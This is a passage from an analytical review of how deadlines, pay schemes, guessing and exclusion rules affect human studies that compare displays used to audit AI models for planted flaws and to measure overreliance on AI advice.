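The scores of people without help fit the prediction about deadlines. When there was a clock, they spent about half as long on each puzzle, and their average score fell by 15 points. People with advice also spent less time but lost at most 3 points. They could copy a recommendation that earned 70% on average, and doing so more often would still not lower their scores much.

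A short summary may have the same effect in an audit. If the summary is usually right, auditors in a hurry can repeat it and score fairly well on average. They will do worst on the models where the summary is wrong, and those models may matter most, because nobody else has found the fault yet. To detect this, a study would have to include some models with misleading summaries and report the results for those models separately.

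The effect of a format may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by whether they relied too much on the AI, and looked at those who got a random mix of help under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the overreliant half scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. This exploratory analysis covered a few dozen people, so the exact figures may not hold up. But people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second, which suggests the habit is fairly stable.

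Everyone had 20 minutes in total, so the clocks changed only how people divided that time among the puzzles. Participants were paid $7, plus $3 for the best performer in each condition, so nobody could earn more per hour by finishing early. The results therefore show what happens when people feel hurried, but not what happens when a session ends before the auditor is done.

### Short deadlines and first impressions

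Time pressure can make people stay with the first answer they come across. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number or suggestion and adjust it, but adjusting takes mental effort, so they tend to stop when the answer seems plausible.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps people move away from bad AI advice. They asked 47 workers on Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass a class, based on facts such as past failures, absences and hours of study. The workers first practised on 15 students and saw the correct answer each time. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice questions. The workers then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer in view.

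For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction by the AI. These were cases of medium difficulty, where a worker who had learned from the practice questions would have reason to disagree. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student in different blocks, in random order. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the limit, so the extra time hadn't just made them more likely to disagree in general.

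As in an audit, participants had to notice planted errors, but each error was a single wrong prediction, which is much easier to spot than a pattern in how a model behaves. The estimate is also imprecise, because each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, or a gain of 1.5 to 27 points over the 15 extra seconds.

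Unlike in most crowdwork studies, workers couldn't finish sooner by answering quickly, because they couldn't move on until the allotted time was up. When people can leave early, raising a time limit from ten minutes to thirty may not help much, because they may still leave after eight. Even in this experiment, only 15 of the 47 workers reported frequently using all the time they had.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) reported an apparently opposite result in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Those with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of time before the initial answer depended on the task.

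The two results are compatible if people in a hurry stay with whatever answer they have first. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, people started with the AI's prediction, and extra time helped them reject it. Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues started with their own answer, so extra time helped them consider the AI's. Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally kept to their initial responses. The results from Swaroop and colleagues fit this explanation less well. When people there answered before seeing advice, overreliance was slightly higher with the clocks (44%) than without them (36%), though the explanation implies it should have been lower. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the clocks also hurried people through their initial answers, which may have left them less confident.

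If the account is right, the order in which a display presents information matters more when time is short. A summary that names a suspect on its first line gives auditors an answer to stay with. An exploratory tool makes them form their own idea first, and a short session would leave them with that idea, right or wrong. Nobody in these experiments used either kind of display, so this is a guess about audits. Researchers could test it by giving some auditors a summary at the start of a session and others the same summary near the end.

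All of these time limits are very short compared with an investigation. *Deciding Fast and Slow* went up to 25 seconds, and Swaroop and colleagues suggested 60. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment that allowed 4 or 15 seconds. Extra time on this scale is enough to finish reading or check a suggestion, but not to learn a tool, abandon a theory or return the next day with a better one.

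### Letting people explore

Researchers who study data visualization have also had to test tools that take time to learn. In *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, Saraiya, North and Duca (2005) wanted to compare programs for viewing microarray data, which record the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes at once. The usual method was to set a task with a known answer and measure speed and errors. Saraiya and colleagues argue that researchers can score such tasks definitively only if the tasks are overly simple and much like searching for an item. The results then apply only to those tasks, while biologists often open these programs without knowing what they are looking for.

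They proposed counting insights, defined as the distinct observations participants make about the data while exploring it freely and thinking aloud. For each insight, the researchers record how long it took to reach and whether it is correct, and a biologist familiar with the data rates its value from 1 to 5. A remark that one gene is high in one experiment earns 1 or 2 points, while an observation that supports, contradicts or suggests a hypothesis earns 4 or 5. Participants start by listing the questions they want to explore, so that the researchers can distinguish answers to those questions from unexpected discoveries.

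The main study used five programs and three sets of data. The 30 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field, and each used a program that was new to them. Six people used each program, two for each set of data. With so few people per program, one especially observant biologist could make a program look much better than it is. Larger groups are hard to arrange because every session needs a qualified participant and an expert to rate each remark.

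An exploratory audit is more like this study than like an alien puzzle, and the scoring method would suit it in some ways. Suppose an auditor uses the tool on the image classifier with the fork flaw and discovers that the network also confuses two species of frog in poor light. This fault is real, but the researchers didn't plant it, so the auditor gets no credit on a test that scores only the planted mechanism. A one-line summary about forks could not have led to the discovery. Tests with a single right answer may therefore underrate exploratory tools even when auditors have plenty of time.

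However, the number of insights people report depends on how talkative they are and what they consider worth mentioning. Rating each insight's value helps, but the ratings depend on judgement, whereas a planted mechanism has a definite answer. A study could use both measures by planting a flaw, recording when each auditor names it, and having an expert rate their other findings.

Timing each insight in a recording of someone thinking aloud also shows when they first suspected forks, dropped the idea and came back to it, whereas a benchmark task gives only one answer and one time per person. Researchers could use such recordings to estimate how many auditors had found the flaw after 10, 20 or 60 minutes, although people who know they have an hour won't work the same way as people who have ten minutes.

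When an open-ended session runs until the participant has nothing more to report, no deadline cuts off people who are using a slow tool. But participants may lose patience before they have found everything they could. Saraiya and colleagues saw signs of this in a pilot study with five users, who were given a practice set of ten genes to get used to the programs. The users knew the set was only a learning aid, but they spent too long on it and were already tired when they reached the real data. The researchers dropped the practice set after finding that people learned the program just as quickly on real data.

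Teaching people the tool before the clock starts can make comparisons fairer to exploratory tools, but the pilot study points to a drawback: the training still uses up attention, even if it doesn't count toward the time limit. Saraiya and colleagues also left initial training out of the time they recorded for each insight. That is reasonable when the user is a biologist who will use a program for years, but it makes a hard-to-learn program look better than it would to someone who has only one afternoon to use it.

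Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006) argue in *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics* that even good short studies miss how people use tools over the long term. They followed the analysis of a set of biological data from the raw numbers to the insights the analysts wanted. Unlike a single session, a study of this kind can show whether people stop using a tool once its novelty wears off.

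### Preference for explorable displays

People often report liking displays they can explore. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for people who aren't specialists in interpretability. One page shows a heat map of how much each word in a prompt influenced each word of the language model's output. Another places the prompt on a three-dimensional plot, near other prompts that the model handles similarly. The third shows a graph tracing the features active between the input and the output. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation next to the displays.

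They tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates. Each student used all three pages and took about an hour. The students rated the plot and graph pages significantly higher than the heat map page. In interviews, they praised the three-dimensional plot and a tool for exploring small parts of the graph, and said heat maps were confusing. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users clearly prefer interactive, explorable interfaces to static ones.

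The study measured performance as well as preference, using three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right on average, students with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small differences as a sign that the application helps beginners to keep up. But scores this close to 100% can't show whether one display is better than another. The students also didn't have to find anything wrong with the model, so high scores don't mean that they could have audited it.

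The stated preference is also hard to interpret because the three pages differ in what they show as well as in how much the user can explore. The paper describes the heat map as interactive too, and students found the main graph overwhelming even though it was part of an explorable page. They may have liked the plot because it uses the familiar idea of placing similar things close together. Separating these explanations would have required a second group of students using a static version of the same plot.

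The written explanations also complicate the results. Eidt and Feldhus checked them automatically against the underlying data, and 87% of the claims about one type of heat map passed, compared with 96% or more for the graph page. Students may have found the heat maps confusing partly because the text beside them was wrong more often. They may also have answered some questions from the text while hardly using the displays. And they frequently relied on the person running the session to explain what they were seeing, which participants in an online survey couldn't do.

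These students preferred rich displays, while the workers in the alien studies preferred explanations they could get through quickly. The people, tasks and displays all differed, so there are many possible reasons, including that the Mechanical Turk workers had a financial reason to dislike anything slow. If so, crowdworkers and people paid for an hour in a laboratory could have opposite preferences between the same two formats.

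## Pay and the effort of careful reading

Reading a display carefully takes time and concentration, usually more for a dense display than for a compact one. If the pay is too low to make that effort worthwhile to them, auditors may skim. Pay can therefore change which format scores better, even in a study with no time limit.

### Accepting advice to save effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show why someone might follow AI advice that they know to be worse than their own judgement. The model builds on work by Bansal and colleagues. In it, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A correct answer earns a reward g, a wrong one incurs a penalty b, and working out an answer takes effort c. P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(human) is the chance that the person is right if they work out their own answer.

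Accepting the advice has an expected value of

P(AI)g − (1 − P(AI))b,

and working out an answer has an expected value of

P(human)g − (1 − P(human))b − c.

Accepting is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Adding b to both sides and collecting terms gives P(AI)(g + b) ≥ P(human)(g + b) − c. Dividing by g + b then gives

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − c/(g + b).

If people didn't mind the effort, they would accept the advice only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. The last term lowers that threshold. Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time. The reward is £0.06, there is no penalty, and avoiding the effort is worth £0.01 to the person. Then c/(g + b) is about 0.17, so accepting is worthwhile if the AI is right at least 63% of the time. By accepting, the person gives up £0.006 in expected reward but saves effort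 worth £0.01. People can therefore over-rely on an AI even when they know exactly how accurate they and the AI are.

### Reading or skimming a display

An auditor with a display has a similar choice between reading it carefully and skimming it. Let q_R be the chance of a correct answer after careful reading, q_S the chance after skimming, and c the extra effort that careful reading takes. The same algebra shows that careful reading pays only if

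(q_R − q_S)(g + b) > c.

Holstein and colleagues studied AI advice, so applying their model to displays is an extrapolation.

A small reward for accuracy can give participants little financial reason to read carefully. The researchers paid one group £0.06 for each correct answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. If careful reading took an extra minute and raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, it would add 0.20 × £0.06 = £0.012 to the expected reward. The study was designed to pay at least £11.40 an hour, or £0.19 a minute, which is about 16 times that gain. The reward for a correct answer would have to be about £0.95 to make the extra minute worthwhile.

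Valuing effort at the hourly wage assumes that a worker could go straight on to another task at the same rate. Participants actually earned an average of £1.81 for a median of 12 minutes, or about £9 an hour, which would lower the necessary reward to £0.75. Someone on the median Mechanical Turk earnings of $2.00 an hour gives up only about 3 cents a minute, so 17 cents would be enough. Workers might also need more than their usual wage if the reading is tedious, or less if it is interesting.

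The same calculation applies to the £0.40 that Sixt and colleagues paid for each correct judgement. If looking more closely at the sorted grid could have made people as accurate on colour as they were with the counterfactuals, a gain of 23 percentage points, they would have earned an extra £0.09 on average. The study paid that much for about 29 seconds, so the bonus gave people a reason to spend about half a minute more on colour, but not much longer.

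### What different payment schemes predict

Suppose auditors are looking for the fork flaw with either a compact or a dense display. The scores and reading times here are imaginary:

| | Compact | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Score after skimming | 30% | 20% |
| Score after careful reading | 50% | 60% |
| Extra time for careful reading | 6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Effort cost at £11.40 an hour | £0.019 | £0.76 |
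| Reward above which careful reading pays | £0.095 | £1.90 |

**Flat pay**, a fixed sum for finishing, sets both g and b to zero, so people earn nothing extra for reading carefully. They skim both displays, and the compact one leads by 10 points.

Workers may see flat pay as partly dependent on quality, because a requester can reject bad work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested this with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk. The workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, a task closer to an audit than most crowdwork is. The instructions guaranteed some workers the base pay of $0.50 if they found at least one mistake. When there was no bonus, workers with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than workers without it. The others probably feared rejection, which would have cost them the payment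 and lowered their approval rating on the site.

**Pay per item** is a fixed sum for each answer, right or wrong. It gives people no more reason to be accurate than flat pay does, and they lose more money by reading slowly. If each answer earns £0.05 and takes 15 seconds by skimming, a worker who spends four extra minutes on the dense display gives up 16 answers, or £0.80. Six extra seconds on the compact display cost £0.02. Workers with the dense display may also quit sooner, which would leave the more patient ones in the sample. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Mason and Watts in which higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better.

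The predicted effect of an accuracy bonus on the comparison depends on its size. Below £0.095, people skim both displays and the compact one leads by 10 points. Between £0.095 and £1.90, they read the compact display carefully but skim the dense one, and the compact display's lead grows to 30 points. Above £1.90, they read both carefully and the dense display leads by 10 points. A modest bonus could therefore exaggerate the compact display's advantage. Real auditors differ in how large a bonus they need before they read carefully, so the lead would shift gradually as the bonus grew.

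Ho and colleagues offered some workers an extra $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus, but so did workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally. The researchers suggest that workers who expect more money try harder to make sure the requester accepts their work. In further experiments, the exact quality threshold made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough to catch workers' attention.

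**A prize for the best performer**, like the one Swaroop and colleagues offered, rewards accuracy only if it leads to a win. If 80 people compete for £3, the average chance of winning is 1.25%, worth less than £0.04. Reading the dense display carefully would be worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning rose by at least 25 percentage points as a result. For the compact display, a rise of less than one point would be enough. The model therefore predicts that many people will read the compact display carefully, but only those who expect to be among the best will read the dense one carefully. If the two groups compete for the same prize, people who suspect they have the worse display have even less reason to make the effort.

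**A penalty for errors** has the same effect as a reward in the formula, since g and b appear only as a sum. A reward of £0.03 with a penalty of £0.03 gives people as much reason to read as a reward of £0.06. A penalty matters more when auditors can leave a question blank. Answering then raises expected earnings only if the chance of being right is above b/(g + b), which is 50% when reward and penalty are equal. People who had skimmed either display would do better to leave the question blank, if they judged their chances correctly. A study would have to report blank answers separately, because a format could reduce errors just by making people unwilling to answer.

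### How long a reward keeps people reading

Auditors can also stop anywhere between a quick skim and a thorough reading. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) separates two influences on how long someone works on a test question: how much extra time improves the answer, and how much the person cares about getting it right. The accuracy curves that compared the imaginary summary and exploratory tool at different time limits describe the first. A reward R for naming the planted mechanism can represent the second.

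If R is the reward for a correct answer and P(t) is the probability of giving one after t minutes, the expected reward minus the cost of the time is R × P(t) − £0.19t. Starting is financially worthwhile only if R is larger than the hourly wage divided by the highest number of correct answers per hour that the format allows. That number was 4.9 with the summary and 0.83 with the tool, so R has to be above about £2.30 for the summary and nearly £14 for the tool.

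If the reward is £10, an auditor who cares only about money uses the summary but never opens the tool, so the tool scores zero even without a time limit. If the reward is £20, the auditor spends about 10 minutes with the summary and 43 with the tool, and the tool scores 57% and the summary 47%. The tool starts to outscore the summary when the reward reaches about £14.70. Low pay can therefore have the same effect as a short deadline. The calculation assumes auditors know how their chances grow with time, but real auditors can only guess this.

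### Mazes with easy and difficult explanations

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of effort and reward in five experiments with 731 people from Prolific. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

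Among the 340 participants in the first experiment, those without explanations overrelied more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the large mazes, where finding the exit unaided takes the most work. It made no detectable difference in the small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which described the same path but took more effort to follow. People who saw the directions overrelied more than people who saw the highlighting, on both medium and large mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion.

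These results support the idea that a display helps only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. The display's format also had an effect, probably because of reading effort, since both displays described the same route. But a maze path is unusually easy to verify. Anyone who traces it to the end knows whether the AI is right, but a person could study eighty heat maps and still be unsure. In the formula, c may be high and q_R − q_S small for careful reading of a heat map.

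In the fourth experiment, a further 114 people solved large mazes, earning $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Half saw highlighted paths and half saw only suggestions. People overrelied less when the bonus was higher. In the researchers' statistical models, the effect of highlighting was 2.47 and the effect of the higher bonus was 0.93, so changing the display seems to have mattered more than multiplying the bonus by fifty. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the two effects separately, but they don't report whether the higher bonus changed the gap between the displays, which someone comparing formats would need to know.

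The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for a display that saves effort. In each choice, 76 people could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer for the option with an explanation started at 50 credits, rose when people refused it and fell when they accepted it. After five choices, the credits a person would give up showed how much they valued the explanation. On medium mazes, people valued the highlighted path 18.6 credits more than the written directions, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 27.8. That difference is about 1.9 cents a maze, or about 6 seconds of pay at the study's base rate of $12 an hour.

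Researchers can use this method without assuming that effort is worth the hourly wage. Those comparing display formats could let auditors choose between an easier display at lower pay and a harder one at higher pay.

### A bonus for independent work

Holstein and colleagues also used their model to design a bonus against overreliance. If people earn an extra amount k for a correct answer that they worked out themselves, the condition for accepting advice becomes

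P(AI) ≥ P(human) + (kP(human) − c)/(g + b).

A bonus of k = c/P(human) makes the last term zero, so people accept advice only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. For someone who is right 80% of the time and whose effort is worth £0.01, the bonus would be £0.0125.

They tested this idea on 180 people from Prolific, 60 for each payment scheme. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose for themselves. The baseline group earned £0.06 for any correct answer. The uniform-bonus group earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had chosen for themselves. The targeted-bonus group earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had chosen for themselves and the AI's confidence was below 50%.

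The time limit also penalized choosing an answer. The researchers assumed that this takes 20 seconds, so a person who did it every time would finish only 15 of the 30 pictures and get about 7.5 right. A person who accepted everything would finish all 30, get about 15 right and, in the baseline scheme, earn twice as much.

| | Baseline | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
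| Accepted it where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Own choice matched the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept less advice, including on the pictures where the AI was weakest. The paper's very small p-values make the evidence on accuracy look stronger than it is. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that difference would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.0, apparently because its test counts statistical weights as extra participants. By an ordinary test, even the 7-point gain on the pictures where people do better than the AI could be due to chance.

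Holstein and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as gaming, in which some people with the uniform bonus noted the AI's answer, chose to solve the picture themselves and then entered the same answer to collect the extra money. Written comments confirm that some participants did this. But the measure also counts people who looked at the picture and honestly agreed with the AI. The uniform-bonus group chose to solve 87% of the pictures themselves, including many that the AI got right, so they would have agreed with it more often even without gaming.

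An audit study could invite the same behaviour. If auditors with a summary earned extra for evidence they found themselves, some would copy the summary and describe it as their own finding. Researchers could instead attach the bonus only to summaries they know are misleading, but that would reveal to auditors which ones those are. Holstein and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their bonus on the AI's confidence, which participants could already see. This would work for summaries only if the software that wrote them could also estimate how reliable each one was.

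### When extra effort improves the answer

A reward can make people work harder without making them more accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people from Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Each correct answer earned $0.50. For a third of the reviews, each wrong answer also cost $0.80, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer (g + b) from $0.50 to $1.30. With the penalty, people took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer over the second, but their accuracy hardly changed.

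People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so reading a review for longer may not help much. If q_R − q_S is close to zero, no realistic reward makes careful reading worthwhile. The participants worked harder anyway, perhaps because they got no feedback after the two practice reviews and couldn't tell whether the extra effort helped.

The effect of the penalty also seemed to depend on the display. One group saw no explanation of the advice, another saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. With highlighted words, the penalty made people better at switching to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right. With written explanations, it made them about 5% worse at this. This is one of the few hints that pay can change how displays compare, but the evidence is weak because each person judged only eight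 reviews under each payment scheme and the researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons.

Ho and colleagues tried bonuses on four kinds of task and found that the bonuses improved quality only on tasks where workers who spent longer also did better. They suggest checking for this relation before deciding on a bonus, but this check could mislead in an audit, because people who are stuck also take longer.

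Economists and psychologists studied how pay affects performance long before crowdwork existed. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Pay tended to help in tasks where closer attention improves results, such as memory tests and clerical work. Introducing a small incentive made a difference more often than raising a small incentive to a large one. Camerer and Hogarth didn't choose the studies at random, and they describe their conclusions as open to revision.

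One of the studies they describe, by Libby and Lipe, used material from financial auditing. Participants saw 28 controls that an accountant might look for in a firm, then either recalled as many as they could or picked them out of a longer list. Some earned a flat $2, while others earned $0.10 for each correct item, plus $5 if they were among the top five scorers. Those with the incentive worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8 for those on flat pay, but the gain in recognition was smaller, at 16.3 compared with 15.8. A bonus might likewise matter more in a model audit where people have to name the flaw than in one where they choose it from a list.

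Incentives can also make performance worse. In a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants predicted which students had won honours, using a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Those without an incentive mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned $0.10 for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A bonus could similarly lead auditors to replace a short, usually reliable summary with worse ideas of their own. In two other studies, people took longer to find an unusual solution to a puzzle when they were paid. Auditors may need the same kind of insight to notice an item that doesn't fit, such as a fork among cicadas.

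Very small payments may be worse than none. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that larger rewards led to better performance than smaller ones, but that people offered a reward could do worse than people offered none. One of its experiments used 50 questions from IQ tests. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe a possible explanation, that people treat the payment rule as a signal of what the activity is for. They might take a tiny bonus to mean that accuracy matters very little. If so, the $0.01 bonus in the maze study may have reduced effort, and comparing it with the $0.50 bonus would overstate the larger bonus's effect relative to no bonus.

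Differences between people can be larger than differences between pay rates. The median participant in the IQ experiment answered 24 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels each and 37 at 1 shekel, according to an analysis by Rydval and Ortmann that Decision Science News quotes. Within the 1-shekel group, the first and third quartiles were also 13 questions apart, at 28 and 41. A study that compares two formats at two rates of pay therefore needs large groups, because in small ones a difference in ability between the groups could easily look like an effect of pay.

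### What researchers usually pay

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI assistance. Base pay appears in 83 of them. Of the 88 that describe any part of the payment, 47 combine base pay with a bonus and five mention only a bonus. These totals imply that the other 36 mention only base pay. The review gives that figure as 41, which wrongly includes the five bonus-only studies.

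Most of the studies don't explain how the researchers set the pay. A few refer to the minimum wage, the platform's recommendations or the time people took in a pilot. The most common type of bonus is for performance, but the rules vary widely. One study paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%, on top of $1 for finishing. Another added 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. In a third, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then gave it to everyone.

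Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how the incentives might have affected the results. The few that varied pay on purpose had mixed results. The maze study found that pay affected overreliance, while another study found that the amount at stake didn't change how much people trusted a model within the range it tested. The studies also used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so these results don't establish a general rule.

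The review excluded debugging tasks, which resemble audits more than most AI-assisted decisions do, and studies that used only employees or students. Its figures therefore can't show how researchers pay people to look for planted mechanisms, but they suggest that two studies of similar displays could use very different incentives without either paper explaining why.

### Curiosity, reputation and duty

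Many people read carefully without a bonus because they are curious, want a good reputation or feel a duty to find the fault. Taken literally, the effort-cost model implies that a salaried auditor with no bonus would never read anything carefully. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out career prospects, relations with colleagues and professional commitment.

Crowdworkers have such motives too; some participants in the maze studies, for example, enjoyed the puzzles. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people who like mental effort are more likely to volunteer for experiments, and that an engaging task can make effort less burdensome and so reduce the effect of extra pay. An interactive tool might do the same if people enjoy using it. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* found that both interest in the task and payment affect how long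 people spend on a question.

The model can include these motives through an extra term, m, for what being right is worth to someone apart from the pay. Careful reading is then worthwhile if

(q_R − q_S)(g + b + m) > c.

In the earlier example, an extra minute of reading cost £0.19 and raised accuracy by 20 points. Someone for whom being right is worth £1 would read for that minute with or without a £0.06 reward. Professional auditors may have a reputation to protect, so m, the value they place on being right, could be much larger than any bonus a study is likely to offer. Their scores would then depend less on the payment scheme than crowdworkers' scores do.

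Adding m makes the model more realistic but harder to test, since a suitable value of m can explain almost any behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to measure motivation separately and check whether a bonus has less effect on people who care more. In a similar test, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy difficult thinking, and expected explanations to make less difference to those who enjoy it. They did not find this pattern on the large mazes, but they did find it in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes.

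Careful reading also takes effort when people are strongly motivated. Holstein and colleagues expect overreliance to be a particular problem in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make careful checking harder. An auditor with a dozen models to examine in a week may skim a dense display of each one, however much they want to find the flaws.

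## Skimming, guessing and exclusion in crowdworker samples

People who skim a display usually still have to give an answer. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. Some respondents read the question but take the first reasonable answer, while others barely read it and answer more or less at random. He argued that people satisfice more when the task is hard, when their ability is low and when they lack motivation. Low pay is one possible reason for lacking motivation.

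Satisficing can take several forms in an audit. An auditor with eighty "cicada" photographs might look only at the first, see a plate and answer "plate". Another, choosing from a list of eight possible triggers, might pick "leaf" because the pictures look green. A third might notice that some of the photographs are blurred, report blur as the flaw and stop before reaching the forks. Krosnick's account predicts more satisficing with a dense display than with a compact one, because the dense display makes the task harder.

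### How guessing changes the comparison

Suppose a share q of the people in a group guess at random among k options, and the rest are right with probability p. The guessers are right 1/k of the time, so the observed accuracy is

(1 − q)p + q/k.

If the same share q of people guess with both displays, q/k cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The measured difference between the displays is then (1 − q) times the true difference, and the better display still scores higher. With 30% guessing, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7, and a study needs about twice as many people to detect it as it would without guessing.

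Unequal guessing can reverse the order. In this invented example there are eight options, as in the multiple-choice questions that Casper and colleagues used:

| | Compact | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people who try (p) | 50% | 60% |
| Share who guess (q) | 10% | 40% |
| Observed accuracy | 46% | 41% |

Among people who read the display, those given the dense version do better than those given the compact one, but the dense group as a whole scores 5 points lower because more of its members guess. If 10% of the compact group guess, the dense group scores lower overall once more than 29% of its members guess. Recruiting thousands more people would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the order.

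Whether the order is wrong depends on who will use the display. A company that plans to give it to hurried crowdworkers should expect something like the 41%, while a team whose auditors will read everything needs to know p.

Researchers who know q, the share of participants who guess, can calculate the accuracy of the rest as p = (observed accuracy − q/k)/(1 − q), where k is the number of answer options. They could estimate q by adding a question that anyone who looked at the display would get right. If 65% of the dense group answered an easy eight-option question correctly, about 40% of them were probably guessing. But people may read carefully for an easy question and give up on a hard one, which would make the estimate too low.

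The formula also assumes that people who don't try are right exactly 1/k of the time, but people who take a shortcut may do worse. If most of the first few photographs contain plates but the correct answer is something else, everyone who stops there will answer "plate" and be wrong. With a one-line summary, people who read only the first item have read the whole display, so the same habit doesn't lower their accuracy.

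In the study by Sixt and colleagues, the people who saw concepts scored only 32%. Random guessing can't explain this, since guessers would have scored 50% on average. If a fifth of the group had guessed, the others must have averaged 28%.

### Checks and what they cost

Attention checks are questions with an obvious or stated answer, included to catch people who aren't reading. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, give the example of an instruction to select "disagree" for a particular item. Such a check doesn't catch people who read every question but skim the photographs. Researchers could instead ask about the display, for example how many of the first ten pictures contain a plate. This would test whether auditors look at the photographs, but it would also prompt them to look for objects on tables, which would probably lead them to notice the forks.

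Practice questions show whether people understand the task. Excluding those who fail can remove many participants, and Lage and colleagues kept fewer than half of theirs. *ACORN* (2024), a collection of explanations rated for quality, was stricter. It required Mechanical Turk workers to pass a qualification test and then take part in trial rounds, which also revealed unclear points in the guidelines. The researchers then picked 28 raters by hand. A group chosen this way may cope with dense displays better than most crowdworkers would. That helps if the researchers want to know how trained auditors will do, but it is a drawback if the display is meant for the public.

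A minimum reading time stops people from moving on too early, but can't make them read. When Rastogi and colleagues made workers wait, fewer than a third said they often used all of that time. A single minimum also can't suit very different displays, since a minute is far too long for a one-line summary and too short for eighty photographs. On a platform that pays a fixed reward, the enforced wait also lowers everyone's hourly pay.

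Excluding the fastest participants has a similar problem. Someone who reads a one-line summary properly may finish sooner than someone who skims a dense display, so a single cut-off could remove honest readers from one group and keep skimmers in the other. Prolific mentions on its product updates page that researchers reject submissions for completion times three standard deviations below a study's average. If a study averages 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, that cut-off is minus 3 minutes, so it would exclude nobody. A rejection counts against the worker's access to later studies, which discourages carelessness but may also make honest workers linger on a page they have finished.

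### Excluding people after they have seen the display

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start. If researchers then remove people for reasons that depend on the display, the groups may no longer be alike.

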